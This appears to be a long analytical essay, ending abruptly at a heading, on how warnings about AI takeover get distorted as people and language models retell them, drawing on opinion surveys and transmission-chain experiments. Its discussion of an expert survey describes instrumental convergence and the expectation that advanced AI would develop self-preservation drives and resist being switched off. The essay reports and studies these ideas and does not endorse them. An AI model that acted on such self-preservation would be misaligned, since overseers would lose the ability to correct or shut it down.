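A takeover argument will turn into a warning about jobs only if listeners expect warnings about AI to be about jobs. Nobody can use convergence to the prior to predict what an audience will pass on without first measuring what that audience expects. Recent surveys come close to measuring this, and they don't support simply treating job loss as familiar and takeover as unfamiliar. In one large American survey, people explaining why they thought AI was risky mentioned it taking over as often as job loss.

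### What people mention without a list

An open question lets people answer in their own words, which researchers later sort into categories, while a prompted question gives them a list of harms to choose from or rate. Open answers are the better guide to retelling, because someone telling a friend about AI has no list to consult and will fill any gaps in memory with something that comes to mind easily. Prompted answers show which harms people accept as worrying once a pollster has named them. They are also relevant to retelling, because a listener has just heard someone make the takeover claim and should remember it more easily if they recognise it.

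Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel W173* (2025) surveyed 5,023 American adults from 9 to 15 June 2025, and 57% rated AI's risks for society as high or very high. In an open-ended question, Pew asked 1,515 of that group for "the main reason you rate the risks of artificial intelligence (AI)" that way. The most common answer, at 27%, was that AI erodes human abilities and connections, usually by making people dependent or lazy. Another 18% mentioned false or inaccurate information, and 11% mentioned people using AI for bad purposes. Job loss and "AI taking over" each came to 9%, and 8% said that nobody has control over AI.

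Some of the answers about control had little to do with machines pursuing their own goals. Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025) quotes a man whose worry was about legislation. He thought society would be "too slow to regulate and control AI". "Taking over" is also ambiguous. A teacher in the same report wrote that AI was "slowly taking over" human traits such as curiosity and critical thinking. So the 9% is probably an upper limit on the share of these people who had a machine takeover in mind. It also excludes everyone who rated the risks as medium or low, so it amounts to about 5% of all American adults.

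Even so, if the man in the earlier example had shared the expectations in Pew's answers, his prior odds of jobs over takeover would have been even instead of twelve to one.

In interviews with AI users, worries about jobs have a clearer lead over worries about takeover. For Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, a version of the company's chatbot Claude interviewed 80,508 of its users in 159 countries in December 2025. It asked whether AI could develop in ways "contrary to your vision or what you value", and Claude also sorted the answers. Jobs and the economy came up in 22% of interviews and malicious use in 13%. Existential risk, a category that includes both uncontrollable AI and extinction, came up in 7%, less than a third as often as jobs and the economy.

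These users aren't typical of the public, since they had all found a chatbot useful enough to keep using. The interviewer asked about their hopes before their concerns. Many hoped AI would help them at work, which may have led them to think of jobs when it asked about their concerns. Expectations also differ by region. Anthropic found that people in Africa, South and Southeast Asia, and South and Central America tended to worry about unreliability and jobs rather than existential risk.

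Slingshot Strategies' *Americans on AI, In Their Own Words*, an open-answer poll by a political consultancy, found that the most common worries were lack of regulation, job loss and misinformation. So job loss is a common answer to open questions, but not always the most common, and people sometimes mention takeover nearly as often.

The leading answer in Pew's survey suggests another way the takeover argument could become familiar. Someone who remembers that people could permanently lose control, but forgets that the AI systems have goals, might reasonably think the warning is about dependence. They might then tell the next person that *we'll rely on AI so much that we forget how to think for ourselves*. This is closer to the original than "AI will take our jobs", because people still lose control of something. A coder who checks retellings only for mentions of jobs and misuse would miss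 this change.

Pew's answers also allow a rough prediction about long chains of retelling. If people expect each kind of warning about as often as Pew's respondents mentioned each kind of harm, and listeners sample from their beliefs, about a quarter of long chains would end with lost abilities, and about 8% each with job loss and takeover. The prediction is rough because Pew asked people to justify their own view of the risks, not what they would expect someone else to warn about.

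### What people choose from a list

People cite job loss as a concern much more often when they see it on a list. Anthropic (2026) surveyed 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over in November and December 2025. Participants saw 20 possible harms, marked each one that concerned them personally and rated how worried they were. Job loss worried 64% of them and was the top concern in every state. Dependence on AI for thinking followed at 56%, and misinformation at 52%.

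Anthropic gives no exact figure for AI "going rogue", but its summary implies that between a quarter and half of participants worried about it. Each harm on the list worried at least a quarter of participants, and only the top three worried a majority. Criminal use, surveillance and terrorism all worried more people than AI going rogue did.

| Harm | Pew Research Center, open question | Anthropic, open interviews | Anthropic, list of 20 harms |
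|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker human abilities | 27% | 16% | 56% |
| False information | 18% | 14% | 52% |
| Misuse | 11% | 13% | 25–50% |
| Job loss | 9% | 22% | 64% |
| AI taking over or going rogue | 9% | 7% | 25–50% |

The list is one reason the last column is so much higher. Another is that Pew asked for the main reason behind a judgement, while Anthropic's survey let people mark as many worries as they had. Someone could worry about losing their job without thinking it the main reason AI is dangerous.

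Other prompted questions also show that people readily connect AI with jobs. *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* (Balara, 2026) reports a Fox News poll in which 56% of American voters said AI hurts job creation and 21% said it helps. On privacy, 63% said it hurts and 13% said it helps.

When a pollster raises the possibility, many people also accept that AI could end humanity. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* discusses a national poll of 3,008 registered voters, conducted between 29 May and 3 June 2026, in which 27% said that AI was likely to make humanity extinct. Only 6% of voters named AI as one of their top two issues. A quarter of all voters expected extinction but left AI out of their top two, and they made up more than nine in ten of those who expected it.

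In an earlier YouGov poll of 20,810 American adults, 46% said they were very or somewhat concerned "about the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race". The 27% came from a different question, and people can be concerned about something they consider unlikely, so the two figures don't conflict. A later YouGov poll found that concern about AI ending the human race had risen since March 2025.

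Jain argued that the danger will remain theoretical to voters until they see AI affecting their own lives. Trippenbach and colleagues, who work in advocacy and communications, say that people are reluctant to think about death, struggle to grasp exponential growth and find nothing in the message that relates to them personally. If they are right, many people could agree with a takeover warning and still have little reason to mention it to a friend.

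### A familiar ending with unfamiliar reasons

Films have made hostile machines familiar. Eileen Yam, Pew's director of science and society research, told the podcast 80,000 Hours that a notable share of open-ended survey answers mentioned *The Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*. But people can accept the takeover argument's conclusion without the reasons it gives.

A YouGov survey of 1,770 American adults in October 2025 suggests that many people already expect AI to destroy humanity. Android Central's headline about the survey was that most Americans think this will happen one day. In the same survey, 61% thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would keep improving but "never surpass human intelligence". The takeover argument depends on systems more capable than people, so at least some respondents must have had another route to destruction in mind, or agreed with both statements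 without comparing them. For example, someone who imagines governments using AI in a nuclear war could consistently hold both views.

*Much of the public is familiar with the claim that AI could destroy humanity, but probably not with the argument for it.* If retellings converge on what people already expect, they should therefore preserve the idea of a hostile machine better than the reasons behind it. A listener who never hears those reasons might supply a motive from films, such as hatred of humans or a desire for power, which could make the message both more alarming and more familiar than the original.

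### What AI experts expect

AI experts don't share a single expectation either. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a study in which 272 experts chose the three of 24 areas of risk that they were "most concerned about causing harm over the next 5 years". Weapons and cyberattacks came first at 26.8%, followed by the centralisation of power at 23.5% and disinformation at 22.1%. Dangerous capabilities in AI systems, the closest of the top five to a takeover argument, received 21.6%. Even the top risk received only about twice the 12.5% that each would have received if the experts had chosen at random. The question covered only 2025 to 2030, so an expert who expects a takeover later had reason to choose something else.

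The same study shows that specialists' concern about a risk can differ from its rated severity. Overreliance and unsafe use ranked eighth among the experts' top concerns but twentieth for severity. Experts could choose any risk as a concern, but they rated severity only for risks within their expertise. The study suggests that some risks may seem more prominent to people who don't specialise in them.

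The best-known estimate of the risk of takeover itself comes from a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers. Some of them estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, the median of the 1,321 answers was 5%, and the mean was 16.2% because a minority gave very large estimates. AI has advanced a lot since then, so researchers may well answer differently now.

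AI experts don't necessarily know the takeover argument. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with graduate training, published research or professional experience in machine learning. (P(doom) is an informal name for someone's estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe.) He asked how well they knew several ideas from AI safety, including instrumental convergence, the tendency of intelligent agents to pursue certain subgoals, such as self-preservation, whatever their main goal is. This tendency explains why a system with a harmless-sounding goal might resist being switched off.

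Of these experts, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the name, and 21% knew it well or fairly well. More of them (47%) knew the broader problem of aligning AI with human values well or fairly well. Many experts might therefore recognise the subject of a takeover argument but be unable to fill in a missing step.

Field found that experts' beliefs fell into two clusters. Some experts saw AI as a controllable tool and tended to agree that people can always turn a misbehaving system off. Others saw future AI as an uncontrollable agent and expected self-preservation to emerge. Overall, 35% agreed that people can always turn AI off, 51% expected self-preservation drives to emerge in advanced systems, and 43% thought people generally overstate catastrophic risks. Yet 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about such risks.

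The experts who knew the safety literature tended to be more worried. Among those familiar with scalable oversight (methods for supervising systems that become more capable than people), 15% agreed that we can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the others. Field suggests that unfamiliarity with the literature may explain much of the scepticism.

The causation could easily run the other way, because people who worry about AI have more reason to read about safety. Safety researchers, about 9% of the sample, knew the terms better and worried more, so they could account for part of the association. The association was also fairly weak, with a correlation of −0.23 between knowing the term "instrumental convergence" and thinking that people overstate the risks, which accounts for about 5% of the variation.

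Field ran a more direct test of the effect of reading by giving each participant one of four passages at random. Three warned about advanced technology, and the fourth was a news article about AI that didn't mention existential risk. Opinions shifted slightly toward concern, but the shift was small enough that it could have been due to chance. Only 87 people reached the last part of the survey, or about 22 per passage, so the test could have missed a moderate effect. A short passage may also not be enough to familiarize someone with a literature. Still, the result doesn't support the idea that experts would become worried if somebody explained the argument to them.

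Some experts' written answers resemble retellings. When asked for the main misconception about catastrophic risk, one wrote that the pressing problem was "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways". Another described the mistaken belief that AI will become conscious and try to eliminate humans, as in many films. The three-sentence takeover argument includes neither evil nor consciousness. Both experts were describing what they thought others believed, which is close to a prior about messages. An expert who expects a film plot may interpret even a careful argument as one.

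Experts who know the argument well still disagree about it. Koçak and colleagues compared optimistic and pessimistic podcast guests and found that they differed mainly in their forecasts and their beliefs about cause and effect. For example, Yampolskiy and the more optimistic computer scientist Yann LeCun both consider human extinction unacceptable and agree about what AI can do now, but they disagree about how fast it will improve and whether people could recover from failures.

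Retelling could obscure this disagreement. In the podcast data, speakers stated 95% of their forecasts outright but left about a third of their causal beliefs unstated, so listeners would often hear that AI will soon surpass people without hearing why that would make it hard to control. Two listeners could then repeat opposite conclusions without knowing where the original speakers disagreed.

### What one exposure does to a listener

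Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether a takeover warning pushes out concern about jobs or misinformation, as it would if people had room for only one worry about AI. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in total: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

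In each experiment, one group read five headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, another read about its immediate harms, another read about its benefits, and the rest saw no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in writing style wouldn't affect the results. Depending on the experiment, participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years or how serious they would be.

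The existential headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They didn't consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. The strongest sign of a reduction was in the second experiment, where participants rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After correction for the number of tests, the drop was just short of statistical significance (p = 0.051). In the third experiment, which was larger, the rating rose by 0.11, which could easily have been chance. The third experiment was also the better test, because each participant rated every statement instead of one chosen at random.

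Alarm about takeover may spread to other harms. In the first experiment, the existential headlines also raised ratings of AI's capability to cause immediate harms by 0.18 points, about two-thirds of the rise for existential harms. In the third experiment, the rise was 0.12 points and not significant after correction. If the effect is real, a takeover warning could make someone more worried about deepfakes, and they might pass on that worry instead of the warning. Part of the effect could come from reading any news about AI's dangers, since the comparison group read nothing.

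Participants in every group of the third experiment considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones, but thought the impact of both would be about equally serious. Someone with these views could pass on either a frightening message about an unlikely disaster or a milder one about something they expect to happen.

Hoes and Gilardi's results are good evidence against the idea that takeover warnings make people less concerned about immediate harms. They are much weaker evidence about which harm those people will mention later, because a participant can give both takeover and misinformation the maximum rating, while a person with one sentence to say about AI usually has to pick one subject.

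A live talk appears to have had a larger effect. For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Greg Kestin and Nate Soares asked 89 people at Harvard the same questions before and after Soares spoke about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his 2025 book with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes, then Kestin raised counterarguments in a longer conversation. Respondents' mean estimate of the probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment if AI companies proceed largely unimpeded rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

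The 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject changed their estimates the most, by 12 percentage points on average, and none of them lowered theirs. People who had heard a great deal changed theirs by 3 points. This fits the earlier formula, in which listeners give more weight to a message when their prior is less firm. Two of the ten self-described experts lowered their estimates and none raised theirs, but ten people are too few to show a trend.

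The talk had less influence than the triclosan conversations. If the talk's message was close to certainty, say 97.5%, the average listener closed about 14% of the gap between their starting estimate and the message. Moussaïd and colleagues estimated the equivalent figure in their chains at about 45%. The comparison is loose, because one study measured probabilities and the other measured concern, and Kestin's counterarguments made the Harvard message less one-sided than the book. The audience had also chosen to attend a talk about extinction, and some may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, who was measuring his own talk's effect.

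Multiplying the effect of one exposure by the number of retellings would not reliably predict the effect of the whole chain, because the second listener hears only the first listener's version, which may be about a different harm. Researchers could extend either study by asking participants to write to a friend a few days later about what they had heard, then giving the letters to a new group.

### How writers shorten these messages

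Published summaries give a rough idea of how people change a message even when they can check the original. The title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book presents death as the certain result of building the technology. In their paper, Kestin and Soares describe the talk as making the case that sufficiently advanced AI "poses an extinction threat". This is less alarming, because a threat may not come true, but the harm is still extinction. Soares helped write both versions, so he hadn't forgotten the stronger claim; a cautious tone is more usual in a research paper than on a book cover.

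The headline of Jain's discussion makes the danger sound milder than the poll did and the voters more reckless, though the subject is still extinction. Voters had called extinction "likely", but the headline was only that AI "could" end humanity. They had also left AI out of their top two issues, and the headline described this as not caring.

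## How knowledge, stress and mixed company change the outcome

Two people who expect the same things from AI may still retell a warning differently if one of them has read more about the subject or has just been under stress. The other people in the chain also matter, because people with loose expectations tend to adjust to people with firm ones. Researchers have studied these influences with subjects such as nuclear energy, triclosan and Australian politics, so applying their results to an AI takeover argument takes some guesswork.

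### People who say they know more

In the nuclear energy and food additive chains, Jagiello and Hills asked participants how much they already knew about their topic. People who rated their knowledge ten points higher on a 0–100 scale wrote messages about 3.6 percentage points less negative (a coefficient of −0.36). This estimate controls for how negative the message they received was and how dangerous they had thought the topic was.

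The effect could build up in a chain of well-informed people. Because writers passed on about 57% of any difference in the negativity of what they had read, part of each reduction carries over to the next message. If everyone rated their knowledge ten points higher, the regression implies that messages would eventually settle about 8 points lower:

3.6 / (1 − 0.57) ≈ 8

The effect of a single informed person fades sooner. If a specialist writes a message that is ten points less negative than usual, the next person's message will be about 5.7 points less negative, and the ones after that 3.2 and 1.8. Most of the specialist's restraint would disappear within three or four retellings among the general public.

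Knowledge seemed to help less with nuclear energy, the more frightening topic, than with food additives. The coefficient was −0.48 for food additives but only −0.22 for nuclear energy, where it was not statistically significant (p = 0.099). That is discouraging because AI takeover resembles nuclear energy more than food additives. But with only 77 people per topic, the gap between the two coefficients could easily be due to chance.

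People's earlier view of the danger also no longer significantly predicted what they wrote when the researchers analysed each topic separately. But the coefficient stayed much the same (0.19 overall, 0.15 for nuclear energy and 0.14 for food additives), so the most likely reason is that each analysis had half as many people.

More knowledgeable participants also changed their opinions less on both topics. For every ten extra points of knowledge, their rating of the danger rose by about 2 points less. A negative message also seemed to influence them less, although this effect was only just significant (p = 0.046). Jagiello and Hills found no clear sign of the same resistance in what people wrote. A knowledgeable person might therefore stay fairly calm after a frightening message and still pass on much of its tone.

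These findings all rely on participants' ratings of their own knowledge. Markus, Carolus and Wienrich (2025), in *Objective Measurement of AI Literacy*, note that such ratings often have little or no correlation with test scores, including for knowledge of AI. Some of the effect could therefore come from confidence rather than knowledge. The scale's labels reduce this problem a little because they referred to things people had done. For example, a rating of 40 to 60 meant having read more than five articles or a book.

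The labels also show that participants had little expertise. The most knowledgeable third rated themselves between 39 and 71, and only ratings above 60 meant that someone studied a relevant science and followed new findings. The results are therefore better evidence about how casual readers differ from interested ones than about specialists.

With AI, the kind of expertise people have also matters. In Field's survey, academics and people in industry were on average slightly inclined to agree that people overstate catastrophic risks (3.3 and 3.6 on a scale from 1 to 5), while safety researchers mostly disagreed (1.6). The survey included only about ten safety researchers, most of them from an AI safety fellowship, so the exact gap is uncertain. Both groups know far more about AI than the public does, but a chain of machine learning engineers could easily tone down a takeover argument that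 a chain of safety researchers would keep or sharpen.

Giving people information on the spot seems to be a poor substitute for prior knowledge. When Jagiello and Hills showed the original articles to people sixth in the chain, they distorted 20% of statements, compared with 61% among people who saw only the previous message. Yet in the nuclear energy chains, the messages from people who saw the articles weren't significantly less negative (p = 0.157). A link to a balanced article might help the public get the details of a takeover argument right without making their retellings much calmer.

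### Stress before and during a warning

Popovic and colleagues put half of their participants under stress before they read about triclosan. The stressed group gave a short speech applying for a job, in front of two interviewers in white coats who showed no emotion, and then counted down from a four-digit number in steps of 17. The others wrote notes about a job and silently counted down in ones. Everyone then read the same six articles and wrote a message to inform another person. The researchers analysed data from 141 people, each of whom retold the information once.

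The stressed group's concern rose by 11 points out of 100 after they read the articles, compared with 23 points for the unstressed group. The stressed group started slightly more concerned, but that explains little of the difference. Reading closed about 23% of the gap between the stressed group's starting concern and the articles' level of alarm, compared with 43% for the unstressed group.

The stressed group also wrote milder messages. The table shows the percentage of neutral, positive and negative statements in each text, rounded. The message signals are calculated from these rounded figures.

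| Text | Neutral | Positive | Negative | Message signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original articles | 55% | 9% | 36% | 0.80 |
| Messages from unstressed people | 44% | 13% | 43% | 0.77 |
| Messages from stressed people | 49% | 14% | 37% | 0.73 |

In the unstressed group, the share of negative statements grew by a fifth and the share of positive ones by almost half, so the group amplified the warning by one measure but not by the other. The stressed group's messages were milder by both measures.

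This choice of measure would also matter for a takeover argument. A long version might contain a lot of neutral background on how developers train AI systems and nothing reassuring. If people dropped the background when retelling it, a larger share of the text would be alarming, but the message signal would stay at 1.

Stress had the opposite association. People who reported more stress were more concerned about triclosan before and after reading, and people who felt more stressed when they arrived wrote more negative messages. These correlations were weak (about 0.2 to 0.3), and something else could explain them because the researchers didn't control how stressed people felt on arrival.

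The two results are compatible because the body's response to stress outlasts the feeling of stress. Participants felt better soon after the speech, but their levels of cortisol, a stress hormone, stayed high for the rest of the experiment. The more a person's cortisol had risen, the less their concern grew. However, cortisol didn't explain why the stressed group wrote milder messages.

The timing of the stress may also matter. In *Updating Beliefs under Perceived Threat*, Garrett, González-Garzón and colleagues (2018) told some of their 35 laboratory participants that they would have to give a speech to a panel of judges at the end of the experiment. Everyone estimated their risk of each of 40 misfortunes, such as burglary, then saw the average risk for people like them and estimated again. Participants who weren't expecting a speech learned more from good news than from bad. Those who were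 expecting one took in more of the bad news, which eliminated the difference. The change was associated with anxiety and sweating, but not with cortisol. Among 28 firefighters on duty, the more anxious also took in more bad news.

*Under Threat, Weaker Evidence Is Required to Reach Undesirable Conclusions* reports a similar result from a game in which participants used the products they saw to work out what kind of factory they were visiting. People under threat needed less evidence to conclude that they were in the kind they didn't want.

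A takeover warning is about a future danger, so a listener frightened by it is probably more like someone waiting to give a speech than someone who has just finished one. Popovic and colleagues also suggest that people might pay more attention to bad news when the risk itself is causing their stress. But when Bebbington and colleagues used videos to change participants' anxiety, they found no effect on the stories participants retold. There is therefore better evidence that threat affects what people believe than that it affects what they pass on.

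One person's stressful day changes one retelling, and later listeners will mostly undo the change. But a public scare about AI affects many listeners at once, so small shifts in the same direction could add up. Specialists who discuss AI risk every day may find another takeover argument less stressful than a newcomer would. If so, the argument could stay fairly steady among specialists and become more alarming when it reaches a worried public, but nobody has tested this.

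### When a few listeners have firm expectations

Griffiths and Kalish's proof that chains converge to the prior assumes that everyone has the same prior. *When extremists win* (Navarro, Perfors and colleagues, 2018) showed that when people's priors differ, the chain often settles away from the average, closer to the expectations of the people who hold theirs most firmly.

In one of their simulations, each learner hears ten sentences in an invented language and then produces ten for the next learner. Some of the sentences follow a grammatical rule. The population contains two kinds of learner in equal numbers:

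- **Firm learners** expect 9% of sentences to follow the rule. They behave as if they had already heard 11 sentences, of which one followed it.
- **Loose learners** expect 67% of sentences to follow it. They behave as if they had already heard three sentences, of which two did.

Suppose that five of the ten sentences follow the rule. A firm learner adds all ten to the 11 imaginary ones and estimates (1 + 5)/(11 + 10), or 29%. A loose learner estimates (2 + 5)/(3 + 10), or 54%. The firm learner has moved about half of the way from their expectation to what they heard, and the loose learner about three-quarters.

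In the long run, the share of sentences that follow the rule, m, has to stay the same from one learner to the next:

m = ½ × (1 + 10m)/21 + ½ × (2 + 10m)/13

This gives 27%, which is what Navarro and colleagues found when they simulated 100,000 chains. The population's average expectation is 38%. Loose learners follow the rule in 36% of their sentences, down from the 67% they would produce among themselves, while firm learners rise only from 9% to 17.5%.

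The same reasoning works for alarm. If group i makes up a share pᵢ of the listeners, expects an alarm level of μᵢ and gives the message a weight of λᵢ, then the average level settles at:

Σ pᵢ(1 − λᵢ)μᵢ / Σ pᵢ(1 − λᵢ)

A group's influence is therefore proportional to its size and to how much its members rely on what they already expected. Suppose one listener in ten firmly expects an alarm level of 90 out of 100 and gives messages a weight of 0.2, while everyone else loosely expects 30 and gives them a weight of 0.8. The average expectation is 36, but the chain settles at about 48. Firm sceptics lower the result in the same way. If the one in ten expected 0 instead, the average expectation would be 27 and the chain would settle at about 21.

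Longer messages give firm learners even more influence. In the language example, a firm learner counts for about 1.2 times as much as a loose one when each person hears a single sentence, 2.3 times with ten sentences and 3.4 times with a hundred. A long message almost completely persuades the loose learners, who then repeat whatever the firm ones taught them. Explaining a takeover argument at length to a general audience might therefore give more influence to whoever has the firmest view of it, including someone who thinks it is nonsense.

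In a more extreme simulation, 95% of learners had no preference about the rule and 5% expected almost every sentence to follow it. The population ended up following the rule almost 80% of the time. (The calculation above gives only 61% if learners hear ten sentences each, so learners in this simulation probably heard more.) When learners chose the most likely answer instead of sampling, almost everyone eventually followed the rule.

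A firm minority doesn't always move the average, because equally firm people on opposite sides can cancel each other out. Navarro and colleagues found a large shift when the people with extreme views were also the most confident and most of them were on the same side. Specialists in AI risk include some who confidently expect disaster and others who confidently dismiss it, so their average may move less than that of an audience with only one confident speaker.

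A chain can also become overconfident when everyone has the same expectations. Suppose jurors have all heard the same evidence and each think there is a 60% chance that the plaintiff should win. They vote in turn, and each sees the previous juror's vote. If they treat that vote as new evidence that is right 90% of the time, the long-run share of votes for the plaintiff rises to 67%, because they count the trial evidence twice. People who have all read the same article about AI could make the same mistake when they hear each other repeat it.

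Navarro and colleagues then used real people to test the effect of a group with firm beliefs. They asked 196 Americans and 124 students in Australia who would win the 2016 Australian election. Participants imagined that a friend who followed Australian politics closely, but had been drinking, recommended one of four names, chosen at random. Two of the names were implausible because John Howard had retired and Gordon Brown was a former British prime minister. About 60% of the Americans followed the advice. The students mostly ignored it, and 58% chose the sitting prime minister, Malcolm Turnbull.

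The researchers used these answers to simulate chains in which each person's answer became the next person's advice. In chains made up only of Americans, Brown was the most common answer, at 42%. Adding just 10% to 20% Australians made Turnbull the most common. In chains that were 90% Australian, 47% of the Americans' answers were Turnbull, although they knew no more about Australian politics than before.

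The minority improved the answers in this case because the Australians knew more, but an equally confident group that was wrong would have had the same influence. The question had a single short answer, so the experiment shows how people adopt a conclusion but doesn't test whether they remember the reasons for it. A general audience might adopt a specialist's conclusion about AI takeover and be unable to explain it to anyone else.

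### Hearing from several people

Most people hear about AI from more than one source, which in some conditions protects an unfamiliar argument. Derex and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who learned once from each of two demonstrators passed on more than people who learned twice from the same one.

But the sources may disagree. Smith (2009), in *Iterated learning in populations of Bayesian agents*, modelled a very large population with two languages, in which each learner hears several statements from different people and then has to adopt one language. Learners gave one of the languages a prior probability of 60%, and 5% of statements came out in the wrong language. When half the population started with each language, the share who ended up using the favoured one depended on how many statements each learner heard:

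- **One statement:** 60%, the same as the prior.
- **Two statements:** 82%.
- **Three statements:** 98%.

With three statements, the favoured language reached 98% even when its prior probability was only 51%.

This happens because learners side with the majority more often than the evidence justifies. Suppose a learner with no prior preference hears two statements in one language and one in the other. If the learner assumes that all three speakers use the same language, the odd one out must be a mistake. Mistakes are rare, so the majority language is 19 times as likely as the other. The learner will therefore adopt it 95% of the time, although it made up only two-thirds of what they heard. As a result, the majority language becomes more common with each generation.

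The starting point also has a permanent effect, unlike in a chain with one teller per listener. With a prior of 60% and three statements, the favoured language comes to dominate only if more than about 45% of people use it at the start. Otherwise the other language does, even though everyone slightly prefers the first.

This could shrink a takeover argument's share much more than ordinary convergence does. In the earlier example, the takeover claim kept a 10% share when each listener heard one message. If each listener hears three messages from different people, and messages are 95% accurate, its share falls below 1% by Smith's equation. Someone who hears a takeover warning will usually also hear two warnings about jobs, and will conclude that the person who warned about takeover was confused.

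Among specialists who consider the two claims about equally likely, the same process would favour whichever claim most of them already make. One research community could come to talk almost entirely about takeover and another about misuse, even if the two communities differed only slightly at the start.

The model's weak point is the assumption that learners must pick one language and that all the speakers they hear use the same one. Smith acknowledges that chains might converge to the prior again if learners realised that speakers differ. Most people know that others disagree about AI, and they can mention jobs and takeover in the same conversation, so the takeover claim would probably do better than the model predicts.

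### Passing from specialists to the public

In a mixed population, specialists keep entering the chain and pulling the message back toward what they expect. But if the message passes from specialists to another group for good, only the later listeners continue to shape it.

The two-claim example shows how quickly this could happen. Suppose that specialists give the takeover claim a 60% chance and the general public gives it 10%. Messages are 80% accurate, listeners sample from their beliefs, and the first teller believes the takeover claim. The table shows the chance that the latest listener believes it too, depending on which group hears it first. (The specialists' 60% is invented, like the other numbers.)

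| Point in the chain | Specialists first | Public first |
|---|---|---|
| After three people from the first group | 62% | 10% |
| After one person from the other group | 19% | 43% |
| After two people from the other group | 11% | 54% |

When specialists retell the argument first, three of them largely preserve the takeover claim, but two members of the public are then enough to reduce it almost to the public's own level. When the public goes first, the claim nearly disappears, then returns when specialists retell it. Specialists who hear a vague remark about AI "taking over" may recognise the argument and restore what earlier listeners left out. Their version could differ from the original because they are rebuilding it from what they know.

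Mixing groups might also do harm if people find it harder to communicate with someone unlike themselves. Crompton, Foster and colleagues (2025), in *Information transfer within and between autistic and non-autistic people*, tested a version of this idea with 311 people in chains of up to six. They expected chains that mixed autistic and non-autistic people to lose detail faster than the others, as a smaller study had found, but they found no significant difference. Being autistic is very different from being a specialist, and the researchers measured how much detail survived, not how alarming it was. Still, the result suggests that mixing people in a chain doesn't necessarily make it lose more information.

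Specialists can make the first listener outside their group more likely to believe the takeover claim by explaining the argument more clearly. If a member of the public understands the explanation 95% of the time, and knows it is that reliable, their chance of believing the claim rises from 19% to 41%. But if that listener then explains the argument with the usual 80% accuracy, the next listener has only a 15% chance of believing the claim.

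## What happens when language models do the retelling

A specialist's explanation of AI risk may now reach the public through a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Someone without time to read a long article can ask a model to summarise it, then tell a friend what was in the summary.

The University of Oxford reports that weekly use of AI chatbots for news has risen from 7% to 10%, based on a 2026 survey of almost 100,000 people in 48 markets. The Decoder, a technology news site, gives a figure of 17% for 18- to 24-year-olds and lists summaries among the most common uses. Browsers such as Google Chrome and Microsoft Edge can also summarise the open page.

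Language models could have learned the habit of keeping the bad news from the human-written text they were trained on, even though they have no evolved fear of danger. An early experiment found this habit in a model, while a later one found that emotional messages became calmer when a model retold them repeatedly.

### An early version of ChatGPT

In *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments*, Acerbi and Stubbersfield (2023) tested the January 2023 version of ChatGPT-3 on material that psychologists had already used with people. They asked it to summarise each text and make it shorter, then gave it its own summary with the same request. They ran five chains of three steps each per experiment. The table gives their estimates of how much more of the favoured content survived, in percentage points.

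| Content that survived better | Compared with | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Details that fit gender stereotypes | Details that contradict them | 6 |
| Negative events | Positive events | 12 |
| Social information | Non-social information | 32 |
| Threats | Other negative and neutral statements | 52 |
| Negative, social and biologically strange details in creation stories | Other details | 8 |

The negative events came from the story that Bebbington and colleagues had used. In one ambiguous scene, a man takes an old woman's bag, either to steal it or to help her. ChatGPT mostly retold such details as negative, as people had.

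ChatGPT favoured stereotypical details from the first retelling, whereas the people in Kashima's chains favoured unexpected ones at first. If this extends to AI risk, a model could drop the unfamiliar part of a takeover argument immediately, whereas a person might pass it on once or twice.

ChatGPT made most of its changes in the first retelling and largely repeated itself after that. Breithaupt, Otenen and colleagues (2024), in *Humans create more novelty than ChatGPT when asked to retell a story*, found the same pattern with 116 happy and sad stories. In each retelling, 55–60% of the concepts people used were new. ChatGPT introduced far fewer new concepts, especially after the first retelling.

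One of those stories was about a lonely old man who bores his neighbours with politics while his wife is away caring for a grandchild. By the third human retelling, the couple were fighting over politics and the wife preferred to be with the grandchild. ChatGPT's third version was still about a lonely man who wants to discuss politics with his neighbours. A model that invents so little seems less likely than a person to replace a machine takeover with a terrorist attack.

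### A hundred retellings by a newer model

Ghafouri and Ferrara reported much longer chains in February 2026. They told Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash to share "the important parts" of a text with the next AI agent. They ran 100 chains per condition, each with 100 steps, and each step started with no memory of the earlier ones.

In one study, a news story about library renovations shrank from 195 words to about 50 as language models retold it. About nine of the 26 tracked pieces of information survived, and most of the losses came in the first 20 steps. The name of the city survived in every chain of retellings. Hedges had a half-life of one step, so a councilman's warning that costs were "likely to increase" could quickly lose its "likely". But the story contained only two hedges, too few to show how fast hedges disappear in general.

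In a second study, Ghafouri and Ferrara tested certainty more thoroughly by writing ten versions of a short text about artificial sweeteners, from very tentative to absurdly confident. The versions ranged in assertiveness from 2.4 to 7.2 on a scale from 0 to 10, and after 100 steps all ten converged near 4.4. The two most tentative versions gained an average of 1.7 points, and the three most confident lost about 2.3.

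A language model may add caution as well as remove it. It might drop a "could" from a tentative takeover argument, but it would probably add one to "AI will kill us all within years". A model's summary could therefore partly undo the sharpening that earlier human retellers caused.

#### Arguments that compete

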